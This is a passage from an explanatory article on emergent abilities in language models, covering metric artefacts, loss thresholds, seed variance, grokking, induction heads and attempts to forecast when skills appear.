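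Chance may also have produced some of the reported jumps, because anyone who searches through enough curves will find a few that look abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that BIG-bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family. Their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough for some to look emergent by chance.

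### Making jumps on purpose

If strict metrics can create jumps, researchers should be able to use them to produce jumps wherever they like. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image networks because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in such networks.

They first trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a stricter metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

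They did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually as the networks got larger, but a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly. They got a similar result with handwritten digits and a different kind of network, especially when they plotted only a few network sizes.

These experiments show that a strict metric is enough to create an apparent jump. A sudden change inside a model could produce a similar curve, so the experiments cannot establish that strict metrics caused the jumps in language models.

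### When only the whole answer counts

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. In Wei's example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei adds that researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so a benchmark should measure what users want. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a continuous metric can improve smoothly without explaining why exact match, the score they care about, suddenly rises.

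Strict scoring matters even more in long tasks. Barak points out that a model reasoning in steps often has to get all of them right, because one mistake can send the rest off course. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out what this means for the length of task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, it completes H steps with probability p^H. The longest task it can finish with success rate s is therefore:

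H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete a 693-step task equally often. On a benchmark of single steps, this tenfold gain in task length would appear as an improvement of less than one percentage point. The same paper reports that real models' accuracy per step isn't constant and that they may correct their mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

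A jump that comes from the choice of metric can still be a real change for the people who use a model. If a program has to run without errors, its users gain nothing while the model gets steadily closer to writing it correctly, and then gain a great deal once it succeeds. The same applies to harmful uses that need every step to work. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric depends on what people want, and that they know of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

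### Smooth but still hard to foresee

The Stanford paper offers an explanation for past jumps, but Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that it doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei similarly argued that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict larger models' exact-match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did.

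GPT-3's addition scores would have been hard to predict even for a forecaster who knew that exact match is nonlinear. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%. From that score and the exponent for ordinary text, 0.076, the forecaster would have predicted about 13% for the 175-billion-parameter model, which scored 80%. To do better, the forecaster would have needed to know how fast the loss on addition itself was falling.

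Measuring that loss in small models helps, but extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose a small model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.30, and a model three times its size does so with probability 0.50. Extending the power law to a model 100 times the size of the first gives a forecast exact-match score of 55%. If the second model's measured probability were 0.45 instead, the forecast would fall to 34%, and at 0.55 it would rise to 73%.

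The task may also have no obvious parts to measure. Arithmetic can be scored digit by digit, but Barak notes that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable ones until somebody has solved it. In that case, even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not show which new tasks the model will be able to do.

Hu and colleagues proved that if success on every step follows the power-law formula above, success on the whole chain cannot accelerate relative to that formula, because the easy steps produce the early gains and the hardest ones limit later progress. Yet on 5 of 8 BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, success did accelerate as models grew, so compounding steady gains on separate steps can't explain it. The evidence is limited to 20 questions per task and models of at most 2.4 billion parameters, but the improvement was gradual when measured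 at high resolution and still did not follow the expected law.

The Stanford researchers sometimes made stronger claims in public than in their paper. Schaeffer said in a Stanford HAI news article, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The paper's experiments involved arithmetic, existing benchmarks and small image networks, and none of them forecast the abilities of a model that had not yet been trained. Miranda was more cautious in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), saying that the jump depends heavily on the metric.

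The paper says that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, but it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It allows that some jumps may come from a real break in a scaling law, or from larger networks learning more of the separate skills that a task requires. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases, since some sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics.

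## Which jumps remain under a continuous metric?

Three studies still found abrupt changes when they used continuous metrics, which give partial credit, and they explain these changes in different ways. Strict scoring therefore doesn't seem to explain every reported jump, though some general accounts still suggest that it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, says in a figure caption that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" when the metric is smooth. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) is more careful, saying that this happened for some abilities and that other studies question how general the result is.

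### Equal loss, equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that researchers should plot scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. The team, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same architecture and method of splitting text into tokens. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested checkpoints saved during training. They trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each.

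The team scored the models on 12 datasets, six in each language, ranging from trivia to school mathematics. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was small and had trained for a long time and the other was larger and had trained briefly. When the team plotted the scores against compute instead, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tasks.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam (C-Eval), a set of maths word problems (GSM8K), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores in all three long runs stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The threshold was about the same for all four, even though two are multiple-choice exams and two require written solutions.

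Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability also stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose, so strict scoring doesn't explain the flat stretch on MMLU. Noise from a small test set can't explain it either, because MMLU has 14,042 questions and luck typically moves a guessing model's score by only about 0.4 percentage points.

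They therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If η is the threshold and L the loss, the score above chance is:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here f is a function that rises as the loss falls. To connect this with model size, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed amount of data, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability then appears at the size where L(N) equals η:

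N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This formula helps explain why thresholds in model size varied so much between the model families of 2022. Suppose α is 0.1 and more or better data lowers L∞ by 0.05, which widens the gap between η and L∞ from 0.45 to 0.50. The ability then appears in a model about a third of the size.

Scores on the four harder datasets rose only in the three long runs, because the 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance. Du and colleagues checked two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia. The results supported the general link between loss and scores, but the researchers couldn't test the threshold with the available data. The threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

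The curve also bends at 2.2 rather than rising all at once. It still counts as a jump because the rise is much steeper than the flat trend before it, and neither accuracy nor the probability of the correct answer indicated it in advance. But a developer could have found the threshold with fairly little compute, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed it, and that model's whole training run took about an eighteenth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter run. This only works for abilities whose threshold a small model can reach.

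### A better Brier score without better answers

On the same checkpoints, however, the Brier score started to improve while the loss was still well above 2.2. Du and colleagues explain why this early improvement need not be a sign of hidden progress.

For a question with four options, their version of the score takes the difference between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), squares the four differences and adds them up. Lower is better. Now take a model that ignores the question and always gives the same probabilities q₁ to q₄ to options A to D. If each letter is the right answer equally often, the model's average score is:

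average Brier score = 1/2 + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄²

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Average Brier score | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The score halves from the top row to the bottom row, although none of these models uses the question. A model that is confident and usually wrong can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. On a test like this, only a score below 0.75 is evidence that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the Zhipu experiment, scores were no better than 0.75 before the loss reached the threshold.

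Some of the best evidence that jumps are artefacts of the metric is that LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, but that result is now uncertain. Du and colleagues count four tasks in the comparison, with two, two, four and five options. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, because one small model's score would otherwise be implausibly good. Giving every option equal probability would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that (lower is better). If they are right, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confident in wrong answers. But the division is a guess about someone else's calculation, so it doesn't refute the LaMDA result.

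Measuring only the probability of the right answer can mislead in a similar way. Xia and colleagues found in 2023 that models' predictions of the correct option improved smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues object that the models also gave increasing probability to the wrong options, and that the probabilities of right and wrong options separated only late in training. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LaMDA. To show progress on a multiple-choice test, a continuous metric therefore has to compare the right option with the wrong ones.

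### Hundreds of runs of the same model

A graph of score against model size usually shows one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the shape of such a graph depends on luck. They varied the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

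In one experiment, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. In another, with 250 seeds per size, they trained networks to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. By choosing seeds, the researchers could therefore draw very different graphs from the same data and settings. With one seed, performance jumped at a certain size, and with another it rose almost in a straight line. The average over all runs depends on the probability P that a run succeeds:

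average score = P · (average of successful runs) + (1 − P) · (average of failed runs)

On addition, both the chance that a run succeeded (P) and the average score of successful runs mostly rose gradually as the networks grew, but the most common score jumped. For example, if P rises by only 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%, the most common result changes from failure to success.

Strict scoring was an obvious possible explanation here too, because the addition test required every digit to be right. The researchers therefore switched to a continuous score. For each answer, they took the model's loss on the token it predicted worst, then averaged this over all answers. They chose the worst token because one error makes the whole sum wrong, and an average over 40 mostly easy digits would hide it. With this score, the runs still formed two clusters.

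Some changes were abrupt even across hundreds of runs. The smallest networks trained on addition never succeeded, and a distinct group of successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. In counting, every one-layer network, however wide, failed on the longer sequences despite near-perfect scores on the lengths it had trained on. So there seems to be a minimum network size for learning these skills, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

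Zhao and colleagues then studied language models. Training a large model dozens of times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, a public model family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, changing only the random seed.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to 0%. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level at 10%. At the 10% mixture, the smaller model's loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Its loss on ordinary training text,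 the usual measure of a training run, formed one smooth cluster and didn't show the split.

A score near 0% is far worse than guessing and means that the model did not give valid multiple-choice answers. The clusters therefore mostly separate models that had learned the answer format from models that hadn't, and are weak evidence of what the models knew about law or physics. But the format is unlikely to explain the whole MMLU threshold in the Zhipu experiment, because scores on RACE, a reading test with similarly formatted questions, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions.

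In a third experiment, researchers trained small networks from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect one, which moves the first auxiliary, so a network could learn either. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the incorrect rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

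When the networks had six layers and a training mixture that favoured the right rule, most of the 80 runs scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two rules, but some scored 0%. Networks that follow either rule score about 100% on sentences like those in the training examples. This is a small example of the problem Wang describes, because a developer who tested only familiar sentences would think that networks with opposite behaviour were the same.

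### What one large run can tell a laboratory

If these results carry over to large models, the score of a single run is partly a matter of luck. For example, a laboratory might train one model at each of four sizes, with a 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% chance of learning some skill. There is about a 50% chance that the three smaller models all fail. The laboratory would then see no improvement with size and might predict that the fourth model will fail too, even though it has a 60% chance of succeeding. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at the smallest size, the laboratory would need to train 29 models. It may be able to afford that for small models, but probably not for the largest ones.

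Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to predict both how likely a run is to learn the skill and how well a successful run will perform. When a safety team tests a finished model and it fails to show the skill, that result applies to that model, but the team can't infer that every model of the same size, trained in the same way, lacks the skill. If the developer repeats the training with a new seed, the new model needs its own test.

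How much luck matters in large runs is unclear. The addition and counting networks were tiny, and they were tested on longer problems than they were trained on, a setting where results are known to vary widely between seeds. The Qwen models had lost part of their networks and then trained on a narrow mixture of data. The larger Qwen model was also more consistent than the smaller one at the same mixture. In the Zhipu experiment, models of three sizes started to improve on MMLU at about the same loss, which would be surprising if luck largely determined when they learned. But with only three long runs, the researchers could easily have missed differences between seeds.

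### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat while scores on different groups of questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks known for sudden improvement. They grouped the questions by how well models below the jump did on them, then tracked each group separately.

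On the hardest questions, performance followed a U shape as compute increased, getting worse and then recovering. On the easiest, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to rise for the second time. Both groups then improved, and the overall score rose sharply. In an invented example, the easy questions score 40, 50, 45 and 65 as compute increases, while the hard ones score 20, 10, 15 and 25. If the groups are the same size, the average stays at 30 for the first three points and then jumps to 45.

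Distracting answers plausibly explain the U. One MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow without external energy. The right answer is from cold to hot. Small models gave it an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but handles negation badly can do worse here than one that guesses.

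For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new examples fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. The usual explanation is that errors rise because a mid-sized network fits accidental details of its training data. This explanation may not apply well to language models, which, as Du and colleagues note, usually underfit their training text.

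Individual questions do show large reversals. On a question about what is made from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters assigned probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32% to "chocolate". All three were trained on the same data in the same order, but each is a single run, so the reversal may reflect variation between runs. In a counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks got wider because the share of successful runs changed, even though the successful runs kept improving.

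The sorting may also create part of the pattern. The easiest MMLU group includes a question about how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy, because small models happened to give the right option more probability. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, the pattern on easy questions remained, but the hardest groups fell to near zero and didn't recover. Their continuous score also still partly has the Brier problem. It is −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability given to all the options. A model that always picks A with certainty averages −0.75, and one that splits its probability evenly gets −0.56, so a hard group could seem to improve because models became less confident. Three tasks without a jump didn't show the opposing trends, which is some evidence for the explanation.

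Wu and Lo also tried to predict the jumps. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups using only models below the threshold, extended both curves, and averaged them. On MMLU this method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped fit did not. However, they used the complete data to locate the threshold, and more flexible types of curve generally predicted badly. They showed that data from below a jump can help predict it, but not that a forecaster could have used that data without knowing a jump was coming.

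### Which reported jumps survive?

The result depends on the task, and sometimes on which continuous metric researchers choose.

| Test | Continuous score | What happened to the jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on multi-digit sums | Number of wrong digits | Largely vanished, though only four models took the test |
| LaMDA on some BIG-bench tasks | Brier score | Vanished, but Du and colleagues dispute the baseline |
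| Persian-QA, from BIG-bench | Wu and Lo's score | Vanished |
| Multiple-choice arithmetic, from BIG-bench | Two versions of Wu and Lo's score | Remained under one and vanished under the other |
| MMLU | Probability of the right option, and both versions of Wu and Lo's score | Remained |
| C-Eval | Probability of the right option | Remained |

The results on arithmetic differ because of a small change in the calculation. The jump remained when Wu and Lo measured the right option's probability as a share of the total probability given to the listed options, but disappeared when they used its raw probability. The raw probability tracked accuracy less closely, so its smoothness is weaker evidence that models improved gradually at the task.

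MMLU is the best-supported case of a jump that persists, since two teams found it with different models and metrics. Wei and colleagues' three BIG-bench tasks with written answers also still showed jumps under partial credit. Zhao and colleagues, citing Schaeffer and colleagues, report that 8% of BIG-bench's most abrupt tasks remain emergent. This figure appears to come from subtracting the 92% of jumps that occurred under exact match or multiple-choice grade. If so, it is the share of jumps first seen under other metrics, and does not show how many would remain after rescoring.

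The three studies don't settle whether other well-known jumps would remain under a continuous metric. None of them tested Word in Context or TruthfulQA, and Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by whether the final answer was right. A model has to get several steps right to solve a GSM8K problem, so the flat stretch above a loss of 2.2 could hide steady progress on single steps. That progress is hard to measure because many different solutions lead to the same answer, and the probability of any one of them is a poor guide to the model's ability. Repeated sampling, as in Hu and colleagues' PassUntil, would suit GSM8K better.

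## Why would a network learn a skill abruptly?

Researchers can't tell from test scores why a skill appeared abruptly, so they have trained small networks on simple tasks and tracked what changed inside them. They understand two cases fairly well. In the first, called grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples begins, much later, to solve new ones. In the second, a language model forms a mechanism called an induction head, which helps it use text from earlier in the prompt. Both changes happen while a single network is training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes.

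### Grokking

Modular arithmetic works like a clock with any number of hours. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, on tables of such calculations, mostly modulo 97. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. Each network saw a random part of a table and had to fill in the rest. The researchers replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

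Their best-known run trained the network on half of the division table. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of its parameters. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Its loss on the unseen half rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. A researcher who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

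The length of the delay depends on the training data. On another task, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, shrinking it by one percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on training examples and unseen ones rose more or less together. Weight decay, which pushes the network's parameters towards zero during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method. The researchers left weight decay out of the division run to emphasise how late generalisation can come.

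Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler statistical methods, including linear regression. The long delay between memorising and generalising therefore seems to come from particular combinations of data and training method. It may be uncommon in language models because they usually underfit their training text.

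### How the network learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that one small transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turns addition into rotation around a circle:

1. It converts each number a into an angle, w·a, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through k full circles, which leaves it where it started.
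2. It combines the angles of a and b with the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, its highest value, when c is right.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 modulo 113. For c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. With k = 1, however, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as high. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the cosines for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

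When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% instead, its performance improved slightly. This is good evidence that the network uses the rotation method.

Knowing the method let them go back through the training run and measure how much of it was in place at each point. They used two progress measures, quantities that move before the visible score does. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the rotation method develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples without those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on rotation for sums that it had previously memorised. An epoch in this table is one pass through the training examples:

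| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network built the rotation method gradually over about 8,000 epochs. Its loss on unseen sums hardly changed during that time because the memorised part of the network was still distorting its answers. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised part, which needed larger parameters than the rotation method. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). But Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause.

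The abrupt change in score thus had a gradual cause, and someone with the right measurements could have tracked it. But the researchers identified the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so a tester at epoch 5,000 would not have known which ones to measure. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures are specific to this task and that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

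### Induction heads

Induction heads matter more for language models because they appear in models trained on ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines them in 34 transformers. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head works with another head in an earlier layer to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text.

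Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs", with each word treated as one token for simplicity. The head in the earlier layer has already attached to each token a record of the one before it, so "Dursley" is marked as having followed "Mrs". The induction head matches the current "Mrs" to that record and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule is that if B followed A earlier in the text, B is likely to follow A again. It works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

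Olsson and colleagues measured how much models benefit from earlier text by comparing their loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with at least two layers, the difference was less than 0.15 early in training and rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.15 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.16 times as much probability as the 50th, and 0.4 means about 1.5 times. The difference then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in models of very different sizes.

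Induction heads formed in the same window. A small bump also appeared in the overall loss curve, which is unusual because most new skills affect average loss far too little to be visible there. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models got better at predicting the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

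Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers also altered the models. One-layer transformers normally can't form induction heads, and they never learned to use earlier text well. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models learned to use earlier text well, and deeper models learned sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced how much they benefited from earlier text.

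The evidence was weaker for large models, because the researchers hadn't removed heads from them and had observed them at only about 15 points in training. They acknowledged that the window might mark a broader change, such as the model learning to combine its layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy in predicting artificial token sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. These results show that the heads are needed for repeating patterns of that kind, but not that they account for everything large models learn from a prompt.

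The skill may appear abruptly because the two heads depend on each other. The induction head has nothing to match until the earlier head has recorded which token came before, and that record may be of little use without the induction head. Strengthening either head alone therefore does little to improve the network's predictions at first, but each improvement in one makes the other more useful.

The timing also depends on the training setup. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. They used a simplified transformer and task, and the result may not carry over exactly to real language models.

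### How a smooth loss can hide abrupt skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered a mathematical account of how loss can fall smoothly while networks learn skills abruptly. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a network either has each one or lacks it. In their account, networks learn the most frequently needed quanta first, and the loss falls smoothly because it averages over a huge number of small jumps.

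If skill 1 is the most useful, skill 2 the next, and so on, the model assumes that the share of predictions that need skill k is:

p_k = k^(−(a+1)) / ζ(a+1)

Here a is a positive constant, and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^(−(a+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs only one skill, and that learning a skill always reduces the loss on the predictions that need it by the same amount, d. After a network has learned the first n skills, the loss that it could still remove is d multiplied by the share of predictions that need a later skill. Replacing the sum by an integral gives:

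remaining loss = d · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ d / (a · ζ(a+1)) · n^(−a)

The remaining loss is therefore roughly proportional to n^(−a), a smooth power law, although every skill arrived in a single jump.

With a = 1, the frequency of skill k is proportional to 1/k², and ζ(2) is about 1.64. The integral of 1/k² from n to infinity is 1/n, so doubling the number of skills roughly halves the remaining loss:

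| Skills learned | Share of removable loss remaining | Share of predictions that need the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.50% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |

When the network learns the 101st skill, the average loss falls by 0.006% of the total removable loss, too little to notice on a graph. But on a benchmark of just that skill, the network would go from failing to succeeding.

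The model assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A network twice as large then holds twice as many skills, and the loss falls as N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters. The model also assumes that a skill needed half as often takes twice as many training steps to learn. With a = 1, training for twice as long then gives the network only about 1.4 times as many skills.

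Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 small tasks. Each task was to tell whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones included an odd or even number of ones. They made some tasks much more common than others, following a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the loss can fall smoothly even when networks learn each skill abruptly, but the researchers had built the required frequencies into the data.

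The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured how well the public Pythia models predicted roughly 10 million tokens of ordinary text. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single skill. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens need several skills, but acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. Because they had only one training run at each size, some of the abrupt drops could also be noise from the random seed.

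The researchers also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens by which parts of a small Pythia model they seemed to use. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and the researchers measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a fairly weak test of it.

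If the theory is right, a benchmark score jumps when it depends on one skill, or on several that networks learn at about the same time, and rises gradually when it depends on skills that they learn at different times. The theory also suggests a way to forecast when networks will learn a skill, by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. But nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably for a complex skill.

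Predictions of timing also depend heavily on details of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes the Domino model as an alternative for training methods that adapt the size of their steps. In that model, the time needed to reach the nth skill is proportional to n, so the 100th skill takes 100 times as long to learn as the first. Michaud and colleagues' assumptions imply that it takes 10,000 times as long when a = 1. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes real scaling either.

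### Attempts to predict the change

Some simplified settings do have the order parameters that Wang says the field lacks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a theory of grokking in which a two-layer network has two competing stable states, one that memorises and one that generalises. In this theory, the order parameter jumps when the generalising state becomes more stable than the memorising one.

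Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, derived order parameters for networks that learn one task after another. Such networks often forget the earlier task. In a simplified version of the theory, the error on the first task after learning the second is:

forgetting = 2 · (γ_RF − γ_rule)

γ_RF measures how much the two tasks depend on the same features of the input, and γ_rule measures how similarly they use those features. Both normally lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0.8, the second task causes no forgetting. If γ_RF is 0.8 but γ_rule is only 0.1, the error is 1.4, which is worse than the error of 1 that a network would get by always answering zero. Forgetting is worst when the two tasks depend on the same information but require opposite responses.

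The theory also predicts a phase transition in networks that have a separate output layer for each task. If the tasks are too dissimilar, the network remembers the old task perfectly but completely fails to generalise on the new one. In the simplified theory, researchers can calculate the forgetting measures from the two datasets and an untrained network, so they could predict forgetting before training. But the full theory of forgetting is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the transition depends on how similar two known tasks are. The theory doesn't predict which new skills a larger language model will acquire.

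In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when induction would appear in individual training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. As the precursor, Howe used the earlier head in the induction circuit, which records the previous token. The runs formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they developed induction (Spearman rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the steps from the start of training to the appearance of induction.

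Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already happening. Howe could also use the precursor to predict the event to within a 300-step window, and the event fell inside that window in all 15 runs held back for testing. Without the precursor, the range across seeds was 1,750 steps. The narrower window is a real improvement, but a forecaster who always guessed the middle of the wider range would have been wrong by at most 13%.

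Howe also looked for conditions in which the method would fail. In a different artificial language, knowing the previous token was useful even without repeated patterns. The precursor formed in all 10 networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction, causing 10 false alarms. These disappeared when Howe also required early signs of copying in the model's predictions. Halving the learning rate (the size of each training step) more than doubled the gap between precursor and induction, so a fixed warning of 975 steps no longer worked. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the warning signal typically came about 84% of the way to induction, and a forecast based on that figure was right in all five runs of a new test.

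These tests are unusually careful for an early-warning method, although Howe registered the predictions without outside supervision. They cover one skill in small networks, and Howe knew which precursor to look for because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how the circuit operates.

### From one training run to larger models

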